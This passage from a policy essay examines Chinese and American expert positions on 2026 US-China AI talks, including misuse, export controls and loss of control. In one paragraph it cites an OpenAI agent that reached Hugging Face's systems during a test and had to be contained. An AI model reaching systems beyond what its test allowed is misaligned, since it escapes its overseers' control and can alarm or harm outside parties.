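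In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Leading American developers also later retreated from their promises to pause. Companies often put other goals ahead of safety, though a worried company may think that stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

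### Public optimism

The Chinese public is also more optimistic about AI than the American public. In KPMG's 2025 survey, 69% of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. A Chinese scientist who calls for a slowdown may therefore find the public less receptive than an American scientist would.

But public optimism does not reliably indicate what experts think, since the Asian-educated researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were more hopeful about AI's overall effects and also gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Public scepticism has not made American federal policy especially cautious, either.

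### Chinese experts on the 2026 dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, which gave Chinese experts a reason to state what they wanted from the United States. Shortly before Xi's visit in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of that discussion. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides held their first AI dialogue within the trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). By the end of the visit, they had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and another round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

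Chinese experts mostly welcomed the talks, but many wanted them to be limited. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. Cai insisted on reciprocity and rejected "being folded passively" into American systems for assessing risk. Zhou Bo, also of Tsinghua CISS, was less demanding. "As long as China and the US are talking, that's a good thing," he said in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

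Others judged the talks by what they would do for China's development. The columnist Chen Xia, quoted in Asia Times, expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and said China truly cared about access to technology and looser export controls. This states the priorities explanation clearly, but Chen is a commentator, not an AI scientist. The Fudan analysis makes a related point, calling chips the most "readily verifiable test" of whether both sides are sincere.

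Some Americans draw the opposite conclusion about chips. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and that the United States should combine narrow talks with "maximum pressure" through export controls. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* finds experts divided over whether talks require tighter or looser controls. An expert's position on export controls therefore reveals little about how dangerous they think AI is.

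Support for dialogue does not prove that someone is worried about AI, either. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, who values the talks because they give "visibility into where China is going". She also mentions the chance to learn about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

Each government has also, at different times, been the one reluctant to discuss AI safety. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker who worked on the issue under President Biden recalls that China at first gave the Americans "a cold shoulder", partly because of export controls. China changed its approach once it saw that the world expected leadership from the two powers and that talking had little downside. The Trump administration then initially dismissed AI safety. These changes fit a shift in political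 priorities better than they fit new evidence about the danger.

### Misuse as the easier subject

Many participants expect the two governments to agree on AI misuse by terrorists and criminals sooner than on runaway AI. Bessent said in May that the aim was to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Fudan analysis points out that this focus gives both countries a common enemy and moves attention away from what they might do to each other. Graylin also thought proposals on cyber, biological and chemical attacks had better prospects than those on loss of control.

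Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls misuse by nonstate actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Xiao suggests that the two governments could identify critical infrastructure that deserves special protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For malfunctioning AI, Xiao recommends a joint technical group on testing and incident reporting. Xiao thinks that wider social problems, such as jobs and the protection of children, may be the least politically sensitive subject. The Asia Society is less hopeful about loss of control, which its *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* includes only "in the most optimistic scenario".

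Misuse is easier to discuss because neither government has to admit that its own companies might lose control of a model, or let foreigners inspect one. But strict measures against misuse could be expensive for China. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download it, including criminals. Loke considers openness central to Xi's AI strategy, and Graylin reports that foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories. Fu Ying has defended open-source models, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find, but she accepts that they may be more vulnerable to misuse.

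It is easier to agree on general statements and mild measures about misuse than about runaway AI agents. But misuse may be the harder subject if the Americans ask for limits on open-weight releases, because a ban on releasing its best open models would hurt China much more than a hotline for runaway agents would.

Loss of control can also come up in the talks as a risk of accidental conflict. Xiao cites the OpenAI agent that reached Hugging Face's systems during a test, which people helped contain with an open-source Chinese model. Xiao warns that one country could mistake such a malfunction for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Both governments have reason to prevent this even if their experts disagree about AGI. The channel they agreed on in September could cover these cases, but it isn't clear that it will. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain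 Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Chinese experts who emphasise loss of control

Some Chinese experts do not treat loss of control as a secondary problem. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, published an essay on relations with the United States as Trump arrived in May. According to AI Safety in China, its experts warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. They argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance. The timing suggests a diplomatic purpose, but emphasising terrorism, as Bessent did, would have served that purpose just as well.

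Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS told China Daily that chips, computing power and export controls belong to competition between the United States and China. He listed AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as dangers the two countries share. Someone who accepts this division can want China to catch up in chips and also want American help in keeping AI agents under control.

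A scholar at Tongji University goes further and proposes classifying existential risks from AI as a national security issue, according to AI Safety in China. This would put extinction on the security side of the official formula, alongside threats that Chinese leaders already take seriously, without requiring them to abandon development.

Three Americans who raised loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 also came home encouraged. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe presentations at two forums, followed by private talks with Chinese researchers, officials and company representatives, and conclude that there was a basis for structured dialogue. Graylin visited Shanghai three months later and left doubting that such proposals would succeed. Kelly and colleagues went to China to make the case for working together on loss of control, and neither they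 nor Graylin says how many people they spoke to. Their different impressions may reflect whom they met more than any change in Chinese opinion between April and July.
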